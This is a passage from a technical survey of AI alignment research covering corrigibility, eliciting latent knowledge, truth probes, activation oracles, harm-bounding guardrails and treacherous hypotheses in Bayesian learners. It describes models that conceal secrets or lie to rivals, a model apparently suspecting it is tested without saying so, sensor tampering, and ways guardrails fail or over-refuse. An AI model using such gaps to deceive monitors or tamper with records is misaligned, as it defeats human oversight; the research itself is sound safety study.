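Some recent proposals do not derive deference from uncertainty about goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) observes that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to serve a person's interests, and building one is an unsolved problem. The paper offers a way to add acceptance of correction to any goal. Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task.

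*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that such an AI always waits in a one-round version of the off-switch game. With these scores, Rob would ask Alice even if it considered only values from 5 to 60, so the gap in its hypothesis space would no longer stop her from refusing.

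This protection depends on the AI recognising when it is waiting and when it is acting. If it has to learn the scores from data, Nayebi proves that the probability of failure is at most a constant times the sum of its planning error and four times the largest error in its overall score across all possible situations. If the AI mistakes acting for waiting in even one situation, and its other scores are correct, this bound exceeds one and so gives no guarantee.

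## Eliciting latent knowledge: translating between an AI's concepts and ours

An off switch protects people only if they can tell when to use it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI whose plans are too complicated for people to follow and whose results people see only through a camera. The AI may have information that would make people switch it off. The report is about how to train the AI to share that information.

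### The diamond and the camera

In the report's example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. Its core component is a *predictor*, a neural network that predicts what a camera will show next, given earlier footage and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highly.

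Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look normal. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. This information is *latent*, meaning it affects the prediction but isn't visible in it. Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

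The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened. The reporter learns to give the same answers people give. The hope is that it will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does something people can't follow.

To look for ways this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a graph of variables linked by probabilities. The Bayes net is a test case, not a proposed design for AI, and real networks are messier. But the researchers want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a method.

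The predictor's graph might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human graph might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". At least two kinds of reporter could learn to answer questions about the diamond:

- **The direct translator** works out the human variables from the predictor's. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is.
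- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | There | There |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | The diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | The diamond is there | Gone | There |

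People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters match those labels. The reporters disagree in exactly the cases where people need help. If we treat the reporters as hypotheses about the training answers, they are non-identifiable, so only the prior can favour one over the other. For a neural network, the *training bias* acts as the prior, meaning whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit equally well.

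Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. If the learner assumes that each label has a 1% chance of being a random slip, each stolen diamond that people label as safe multiplies the odds in favour of the human simulator by 99, and three such mistakes multiply them by nearly a million.

Better data helps only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, plan a trick that would fool an onlooker, and label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks only three of the others would get the answer wrong, but a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred would get it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

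### Simplicity and computation time

Since the training answers can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for differences in how they work. One proposal is to penalise complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, and that should take less to specify.

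The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's length depends on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the direct translator may get longer. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy for a predictor that models solid objects. If it models molecules, atoms or fields instead, each further layer can make the definition of a person longer. If the human simulator takes a million bits to write down, the standard simplicity prior overwhelmingly favours a translator of 900,000 bits over the simulator, but it favours the simulator just as strongly over a translator of 1,100,000 bits.

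A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can reuse computation the predictor has already done. This advantage might grow with the predictor's size, since a larger predictor does more computation that the translator can reuse.

However, looking things up can also be slow. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, almost any question may involve a great many of them. The human simulator's computation stays about the same if the training questions need only easy inferences in the human model. Some inferences, such as reading an encrypted message, are far too hard for it, but they might be too hard for the direct translator too. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the one against simplicity, because someone might still design training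 questions that the direct translator can answer with much less computation.

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that don't record sunshine. Its developers can reward correct answers about temperature, but they have no measurements to check its answers about the sun.

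The theorem doesn't establish how often training will go wrong. It also doesn't rule out using penalties on complexity or computation, since these can distinguish between agents that behave equally well. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI, whose designers hope to avoid the problem by separating what is true from what people have said in its training data.

### When the human model has no matching variable

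In the vault example, a correct translation exists, and the difficulty is finding it through training. But the predictor's ontology may include things the human model has no variable for, or a human concept may have no clear counterpart in the predictor. In that case, no reporter in the space of possible reporters can answer some questions correctly. This is misspecification, so more labels or a better training bias can only select among wrong translations.

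*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a similar problem for an agent that replaces its own model of the world. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer mean anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

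The paper suggests looking for the translation that makes the old and new models most nearly interchangeable. The agent should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, with as little error as possible. De Blanc measures this error with KL divergence and also requires the two models to predict similar observations.

In a small test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. This preserved the goal, giving the right-hand end a value of 1 and everywhere else a value of 0.

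The ends are easy to match because the agent can see when it has reached one. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would have given the new middle place a value of about 0.5. The search can produce that number, but it doesn't determine whether the original goal should count the middle place. De Blanc's method also works only for models with a finite number of states, and it is too slow for large ones.

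*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies when a translation is guaranteed to exist. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but use different hidden variables, each of which accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if she could work out her variable's value from either part alone.

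The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition. Alice can work out the temperature from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one chunk by examining another far away. Her concept of temperature will therefore translate into Bob's model even if he has no word for it.

The free electrons in a lit fluorescent tube have a temperature of roughly 10,000°C, but the gas around them is barely warm. A predictor might use a separate variable for each temperature. If the human model has only one variable for "the temperature in the tube", no single value is right for every purpose. If a reporter answers "40°C", you can tell that the tube won't burn your hand, but not why it glows. The reporter could give both temperatures only if someone added a second variable to the human model.

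In the vault, the missing variable might describe an obscure property of transistors that lets a thief corrupt the camera's memory. Cotra explained in a comment on ARC's announcement of the report that the method of theft can be incomprehensible as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. Charlie Steiner objected in the same discussion that even "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world. An AI under pressure to find loopholes may find cases where that matters.

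Christiano and colleagues worry that a predictor will do some of its reasoning in ways people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all, rather than simply using a different theory of physics from ours. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee may not help much with this, because it requires the predictor and people to make the same predictions about the parts of the world in question, and a powerful predictor would predict much better than people do.

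Three things determine the hypothesis space in this approach, and nobody chooses all of them. Human concepts determine the questions, training determines the predictor's ontology, and the reporter's architecture, which an engineer chooses, determines the possible translations. For example, a reporter that can only take a weighted sum of the predictor's internal numbers can't represent a concept that depends on them in a more complicated way.

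### Probes that fit the same answers

A weighted sum of this kind is called a *linear probe*. Researchers record a language model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text, and fit the weights so that the sum separates true statements from false ones. They then test the probe on other statements.

Results on harder questions are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports reasonable generalisation from limited supervision and describes probes as a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes generalised well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder factual ones, however the prompt was worded.

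*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduces the ambiguity between reporters in a small game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game requires, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either.

Jayabahu tested the probes on conversations with rivals. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random case where the bit is 1 above a random case where it is 0. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

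| Model | Behaviour towards rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Always lies | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always lies | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained differently | Gives the same answer whatever the bit | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Gives the same answer whatever the bit | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Every model contained the information about the true bit, but the probe fitted only on allies read it backwards in some models and correctly in others. In a related experiment, two probes for the same Llama model both scored 100% on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one scored 8.0% and the other 98.6%.

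Fitting the probes on both kinds of conversation fixed the problem, but required truthful labels for cases in which the model lies. People would lack those labels for an undetected theft. The better probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Since the prompt states the bit, a probe might be reading a stored copy of the prompt, whereas the vault's predictor would have to infer the theft.

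### Training without answers to the hard questions

Some methods try to do without labels for the hard cases. One trains a probe on easy questions and applies it to hard ones, which is the strategy Christiano and colleagues started with. *Unsupervised* methods use no correct answers. A common one searches the activations for a pattern that can be used to confidently classify one of two contradictory statements as true and the other as false. Christiano and colleagues had also considered rewarding consistency, but suspected that a dishonest reporter could learn to be consistent too.

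Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, perhaps because it is less prominent in the model than someone's opinion.

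Another test used statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for truth and for political leaning. Even when the prompt was about truth, all but one family of methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the truth labels. These methods seem to find whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, which may not be truth.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths with political opinions that have no factual answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths, so a confident verdict doesn't show that the question has a correct answer. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the answers to check against.

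In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model how fallible its evaluator is. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and it received some reward for agreeing even when the user was wrong. During training, each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. The test prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a description the model had never seen in training.

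The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. But three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree. The method also requires the model to extrapolate from gullible evaluators to a strict one, and a perfect fake can still fool a strict evaluator. One-digit addition can't test this because people know all the answers.

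### Reporters that answer in words

A reporter can also be a whole language model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Their training set of about a million examples included questions about the other model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a passage.

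They tested the oracles on models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which had been trained to conceal something. In one task, a model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another, a model follows a coded instruction and hides that it is doing so, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. On one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than methods that don't use the internals, such as having the model complete a sentence like "The secret is…".

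The researchers had planted these secrets, so they could check the answers. But the secrets were all things that people can easily name, so the tests don't cover concepts that people lack. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) also warns that, with earlier methods of this kind, a description may reflect what the describing model knows more than what the model it describes knows. Such a reporter would resemble the human simulator, except that it would answer from its own knowledge instead of the person's.

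Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use no human answers in their main training stage. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both learn from the reconstruction error. If the description omits something the activation encodes, such as that a camera was tampered with, the reconstruction should be worse.

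The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The rest may be noise, or information that is hard to put into words. Nothing in the training objective requires the descriptions to be true or even readable. They are readable because both models first learned from text summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and a penalty discouraged the describing model from departing from that style. Claude's way of summarising a text therefore acts as a kind of prior on translations. The descriptions also include invented details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions.

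Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture what drives the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned this plan. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from it and used the difference to alter the model's state. The rhyme changed to match in about half of the attempts.

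Beliefs are harder to check. Before the release of Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe this belief directly, so they checked indirectly and found that such descriptions were more common for tests than for real conversations, and less common after they made the tests more realistic. But a reporter that merely predicted what a person would think on reading the same conversation could well pass both checks.

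## Bounding the probability of harm with a posterior

A guardrail has to accept or reject an action before anyone knows what the action will do. In their 2024 guardrail paper, Bengio and colleagues estimate harm using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, so that the estimate is unlikely to be too low even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

Harm is a yes-or-no variable here, and each theory assigns it a probability for any action in any situation. The designer supplies the theories and the prior. The theorems assume realizability but give no method for finding a set of theories that satisfies it. Bengio and colleagues also leave the process for producing data about harm to later work.

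### The bound for independent observations

Suppose three theories remain, and the system is considering one action.

| Theory | Posterior | Estimate of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The rule picks the theory with the highest product, theory 2, and uses its estimate of 0.30. An average over the posterior would give 0.134.

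Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, this estimate eventually stops falling below the true probability. After enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a higher product only if its estimate of harm is also higher.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and the user can't tell when the system has enough. If theory 3 is true, the guardrail's current estimate is a third of the real risk. The observations of an AI that acts are also rarely independent.

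### Why the truth stays in the set

The general bound drops the assumption of independence. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the running total, which includes that theory and everything ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm in the set. Here is an example with α at 0.05:

| Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ total | Kept? | Estimate of harm |
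|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.02 |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | No | 0.90 |

The guardrail uses 0.20. If α were 0.005, it would keep the last theory and use 0.90.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step, starting from the first observation. Whenever the true theory is in the set, the set's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

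The proof tracks the inverse of the posterior on the truth, or one divided by that posterior. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner gives this theory a prior of 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to a theory that the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The inverse starts at 5. Heads would raise it to 8.2 and tails would lower it to 1.8. Since the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, and the average is still 5. The same calculation works for any set of rivals and any history, so the inverse never rises on average.

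Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the posterior on the truth to a share price that doesn't rise on average. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever rising 20-fold. If the chance were higher, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at 20 times the price. With a prior of 0.01 on the truth, the inverse starts at 100 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, so the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.0005. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set, because the running total of posteriors is never more than one.

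In general, no better bound is possible. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation a 5% chance, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. That observation occurs in one case out of 20, and when it does, the odds of the true theory against its rival fall by a factor of 20 and never recover.

### What a small prior costs

With δ at 0.05 and a prior of 0.01 on the truth, α has to be below 0.0005. If the truth is a 100-bit program, which is about 12 characters of text, a simplicity prior gives it a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³² for the same δ.

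| Prior on the truth | α must be below | Most theories the set can hold | Observations needed to drop a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 11 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³² | 2.5 × 10³¹ | 105 |

The third column follows from the rule for keeping theories, which limits the set to 1/α members. The last column assumes a theory that wrongly predicts harm, starts out as probable as the true theory, and sees its odds relative to the true theory halve with each observation. Until it drops out of the set, it can block every action that it predicts will be harmful. If it differs from the true theory only about an untried action, its odds don't fall and it can block that action forever. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

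Computation is another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They expect to train neural networks to estimate the quantities they need, as in the design for Scientist AI. An agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

The designer also has to choose α without knowing the prior on the truth, since knowing it would mean knowing which theory is true. If α is too high, the guarantee no longer holds, and the user gets no warning. A weaker bound in the same paper doesn't use the set. It divides the highest product of posterior and harm by δ times the prior on the truth, so it still depends on the unknown prior. With δ at 0.05 and a prior of 0.01, the bound is 2,000 times that product. The bound is often above one, so it doesn't limit the probability of harm.

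### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown rewards. There were 10 arms, each with a random subset of 10 possible features. A hidden list specified which features were worth a point, and the reward was the arm's total plus random noise. The agent could observe each arm's features but not the list. Its hypothesis space contained all 1,024 possible lists, with equal prior probabilities.

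If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most profitable arms were therefore the most dangerous, imitating a conflict between profit and safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. They compared the guardrails with one that "cheats" by using the true probability of harm.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
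|---|---|---|
| True probability | Almost none with a strict limit on risk, many with a 10% limit | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None with a strict limit, frequent with a looser one | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Set of theories, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths cut it short |
| Set of theories, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
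| Highest product | Few | Low |

Even knowing the risk exactly doesn't help much if the limit on it is too loose. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. With intermediate values of α, the set of theories performed about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

The prior on the truth was 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. If α is above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates with larger α were at or above the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When the true probability of harm was 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

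The true list was always among the 1,024 in the hypothesis space, which was small enough for exact Bayesian calculations. The experiment therefore shows the trade-off between caution and reward when realizability holds, but it can't show what happens when the hypothesis space omits the true list.

### The same guardrail without the truth

Suppose a delivery robot uses the guardrail with α set to 0.0005. The ramp is icy on one delivery in 1,000, and driving down it when it is icy has a 50% chance of injuring someone. On every delivery, the robot also observes whether the customer is at home, which is true half the time. The robot has two theories with equal priors, and neither is entirely correct.

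| | Chance of injury on ice | Chance that the customer is at home |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Theory A | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Theory B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

After 1,000 typical deliveries, the evidence about customers has multiplied the odds in favour of A by about 730 million. The one icy delivery divides them by about 5 on average, so the odds favour A by roughly 10⁸ to 1. Even if the robot injures someone on that delivery, the odds still favour A by about 15 million to 1.

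The guardrail drops B after about 400 deliveries. From then on, it estimates the risk of driving on ice at 0.01, a fiftieth of the real risk. A smaller α only delays this, and keeping B for 10,000 deliveries would require an α of about 2 × 10⁻⁸². The guardrail would keep B in the long run only if there were ice on more than about one delivery in 80. So whether the guardrail works depends on how often the danger comes up and on how well B predicts something irrelevant to the danger.

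Bengio and colleagues remark that the closest theories can stand in for the true theory when it is missing from the hypothesis space. This is correct here, since the posterior converges to A, as Berk's theorem predicts. But the bound then guarantees only that the guardrail's estimate is no lower than A's estimate, which is wrong.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the assumption behind the results as "a sufficiently broad prior". But a broad prior can still fail in this way, because thousands of theories like A and B could cover many possibilities about ice and customers without any of them being right about both.

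In one of the paper's open problems, Bengio and colleagues ask for bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. This might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. A partial theory that gave the risk on ice and made no prediction about customers would have lost nothing when B did. However, the system would need a way to compare theories that make predictions about different things, and ordinary posteriors don't provide one.

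### Harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded

The guardrail may also need to keep a theory that its data can never favour, as with Bengio and colleagues' pair of theories about real harm and recorded harm.

Suppose an AI is considering a plan to cover a safety camera and then do something dangerous. The theory about records predicts no recorded harm, so its estimate of the probability of harm is close to 0. The theory about real harm gives an estimate close to 1. A guardrail that keeps both theories uses the higher estimate and blocks the plan, but one that keeps only the theory about records lets the plan through.

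Whether the guardrail keeps both theories depends on their priors. If the theory about records starts out 100 times more probable than the theory about real harm, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 as long as the records are accurate, and an α of 0.0005 is low enough to keep both. If it starts out 10,000 times more probable, the guardrail drops the theory about real harm.

A single failure of the records can have the same effect. Suppose harm occurs but the record shows none. If the theory about real harm gave that record a probability of 1% and its rival gave it 99%, the odds in favor of the rival rise from 100:1 to 9,900:1, and the guardrail drops the correct theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore aim to prevent the first case of tampering. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories until tampering occurs. The theory about real harm also has to count tampering as harmful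 in itself, or the guardrail might allow someone to disable the camera as a separate, apparently harmless step.

### Earlier systems that ask for help

The method developed from work on agents that are pessimistic about the unknown. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised reward-seeking agent with a mentor, such as a person. The agent gathers its most probable world models until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, β, and chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best. The mentor chooses the action instead if it seems likely to do much better than that worst case, or if the worst case is zero reward whatever the agent does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become rarer.

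Cohen and Hutter had already discussed a similar pair of theories informally. The agent's reward is either the number someone types on a keyboard in Oxford or how satisfied the people there really are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which theory is correct. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects little reward from doing so, because the people would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter call this only a plausible motivation for pessimism.

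Their main safety theorem doesn't require anyone to define harm. It says that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it. For each such event, they consider a "doom" model, which matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can separate the two before the event, so the doom model keeps its share relative to the truth. While it remains in the set, the agent's worst case for causing the event is zero. Non-identifiability, which usually causes trouble for a learner, makes this agent safer. The probability of failure is at most:

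(1 − β) / prior on the doom model

If the truth has a prior of 0.01 and the doom model is a thousand times less probable, β must be at least 0.9999995 to keep the bound on the probability of harm below 5%. Cohen and Hutter's hypothesis space contains every model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. They assume that the real world is one of these models and that a program can recognise the event within similar limits.

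*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaces the search for reward with imitation of a human demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a way the demonstrator might choose actions, and the system keeps the top ones by the same α rule as the guardrail. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, which is zero when the hypotheses agree. Suppose one hypothesis has the demonstrator braking with probability 0.7 and steering with probability 0.3, while another has 0.4 and 0.6. The system brakes with probability 0.4, steers with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining 0.3.

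In a toy test, the system imitated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. The researchers specified the form of the hypotheses, which gave about 530,000 possible agents, including the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the system asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

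The proven limit on requests is much weaker. It bounds the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step:

sum of cubed probabilities, on average ≤ number of actions × α⁻³ × (24 / prior on the truth + 12)

With two actions, a prior of 0.01 and an α of 0.0005, the limit is about 39 trillion queries, so the theorem would allow the system to ask the demonstrator at every step for that many steps. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator chooses every action, since this could raise the posterior on the truth considerably before the system acts alone.

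They also prove that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set. They acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many contexts, and hope that the best available approximation of the demonstrator will be good enough if it also makes bad events unlikely. This could fail in the delivery robot example, because the best approximation overall may be poor in the rare situation that matters.

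### The dispute over realizability

Cohen presented the imitation learner in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The *inner alignment problem* is that training may select a model with goals of its own. In a Bayesian system, the danger is a "treacherous" hypothesis, which simulates an agent that predicts correctly until a false prediction would serve its goals. If the true hypothesis is also in the set, their predictions differ at that moment and the system requests help.

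Cohen argued that realizability is easier to satisfy for a system that imitates one person than for one that models the whole world, because a world model would have to include a model of itself. The imitator "can just be bigger than the demonstrator". He added that even a world model could treat the computer it runs on as separate from the world, as long as the computer keeps working normally.

Paul Christiano replied that the true hypothesis might be in the space but have a prior too small to be useful, perhaps below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion. He described a case with N equally probable hypotheses and N decisions. At each decision, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. At one of these decisions, the hypothesis that disagrees is right, and following the majority would be catastrophic. The system can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask every time. The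 number of requests grows in proportion to one over the prior on the true hypothesis.

Cohen agreed about this case but considered it unrealistic. He expected most wrong hypotheses to fail on ordinary data almost immediately, leaving only treacherous ones that predict well. The important quantity is then their probability relative to that of the truth. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm whose number of requests depends mainly on that ratio. Christiano accepted that this settled the number of requests for people who behave deterministically, but thought the ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, a treacherous one only 100 bits shorter would have that advantage.

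Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model has to compute the correct answer and also determine when to give a wrong one. Christiano pointed out that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, so a treacherous model might find a compact description of the demonstrator, while the true model has to encode the demonstrator in full. Neither had a way to measure the ratio.

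Abram Demski questioned realizability in a discussion with Cohen under Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He doubted that any realistic hypothesis would get all of a person's quirks right in advance. Suppose the demonstrator, Sally, has strong opinions about flowers and butter, and an honest hypothesis happens to be right about flowers while a treacherous one is right about butter. If butter becomes important to Sally for a while, the honest hypothesis may fall out of the set. If only treacherous hypotheses remain, they can all make the same false prediction, so the system won't ask for help.

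Demski also objected that Sally's behaviour depends partly on when the computer asks her for help, so the model has to include the computer. Cohen answered that the computer isn't among the most important influences on her. He said that he had worked in a setting without the realizability problem and had not claimed to solve it.

Cohen replied that there should be honest and treacherous hypotheses for each quirk, so bad luck would affect both kinds equally. He also expected an intelligent system to generate new hypotheses that combine what the existing ones get right. The delivery robot would arrive at the truth if it combined B's estimate for ice with A's estimate for customers. But it would have little reason to look for this combination, because A predicts almost every delivery as well as the truth does.

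## Making the space large enough: programs and natural language

The delivery robot's guardrail failed because neither of its theories was right about both ice and customers. A designer could try to avoid this by starting with a space so large that some hypothesis in it has to be right. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using every computer program that makes predictions. Hutter (2007) claims in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that this completed the Bayesian framework by providing a "unique, formal, and universal choice" of both hypothesis space and prior.

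### A prior over all programs

Suppose a system has to predict the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a form that any digital data can take. Each hypothesis is a program that gives probabilities for the next bit, and its prior weight depends only on its length:

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

If you flipped a fair coin to choose each bit, the chance of writing a particular 100-bit program would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Weights assigned this way add up to at most one as long as no program is the beginning of a longer one.

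The system updates by Bayes' rule and averages the programs' predictions. To score it, we can charge each prediction the negative logarithm, in base 2, of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. A probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one costs nothing. The average always gives the data at least as much probability as any single program does, multiplied by that program's weight. Mathematicians call this property *dominance*. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a bound from it that holds for every sequence, however long:

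total cost of the average ≤ total cost of any one program + length of that program

The coin described earlier landed heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on. A learner that considered every possible bias never learned the pattern, but a short program can print it exactly. If the program is 200 bits long, Solomonoff's method will give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 200 times, because each such prediction at least halves the probability the method assigns to the whole sequence, and that probability can't fall below 2^-200. If the data come from a random process that a program can describe, the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

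When the hypotheses are computer programs, the designer chooses only the programming language. The definition of a program determines the rest of the space, so nobody has to pick features.

The choice of programming language affects the length of every program. Suppose language A needs a 10,000-bit interpreter to run programs written in language B. A program's length in A is then at most 10,000 bits more than its length in B, so the bound on total prediction error grows by at most 10,000 bits. This hardly matters over trillions of predictions, but over a few thousand, the choice of language can determine every prediction. Someone could even design a language in which the shortest program predicts that a particular drug is harmless. Sterkenburg adds that for any two versions of the prior, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

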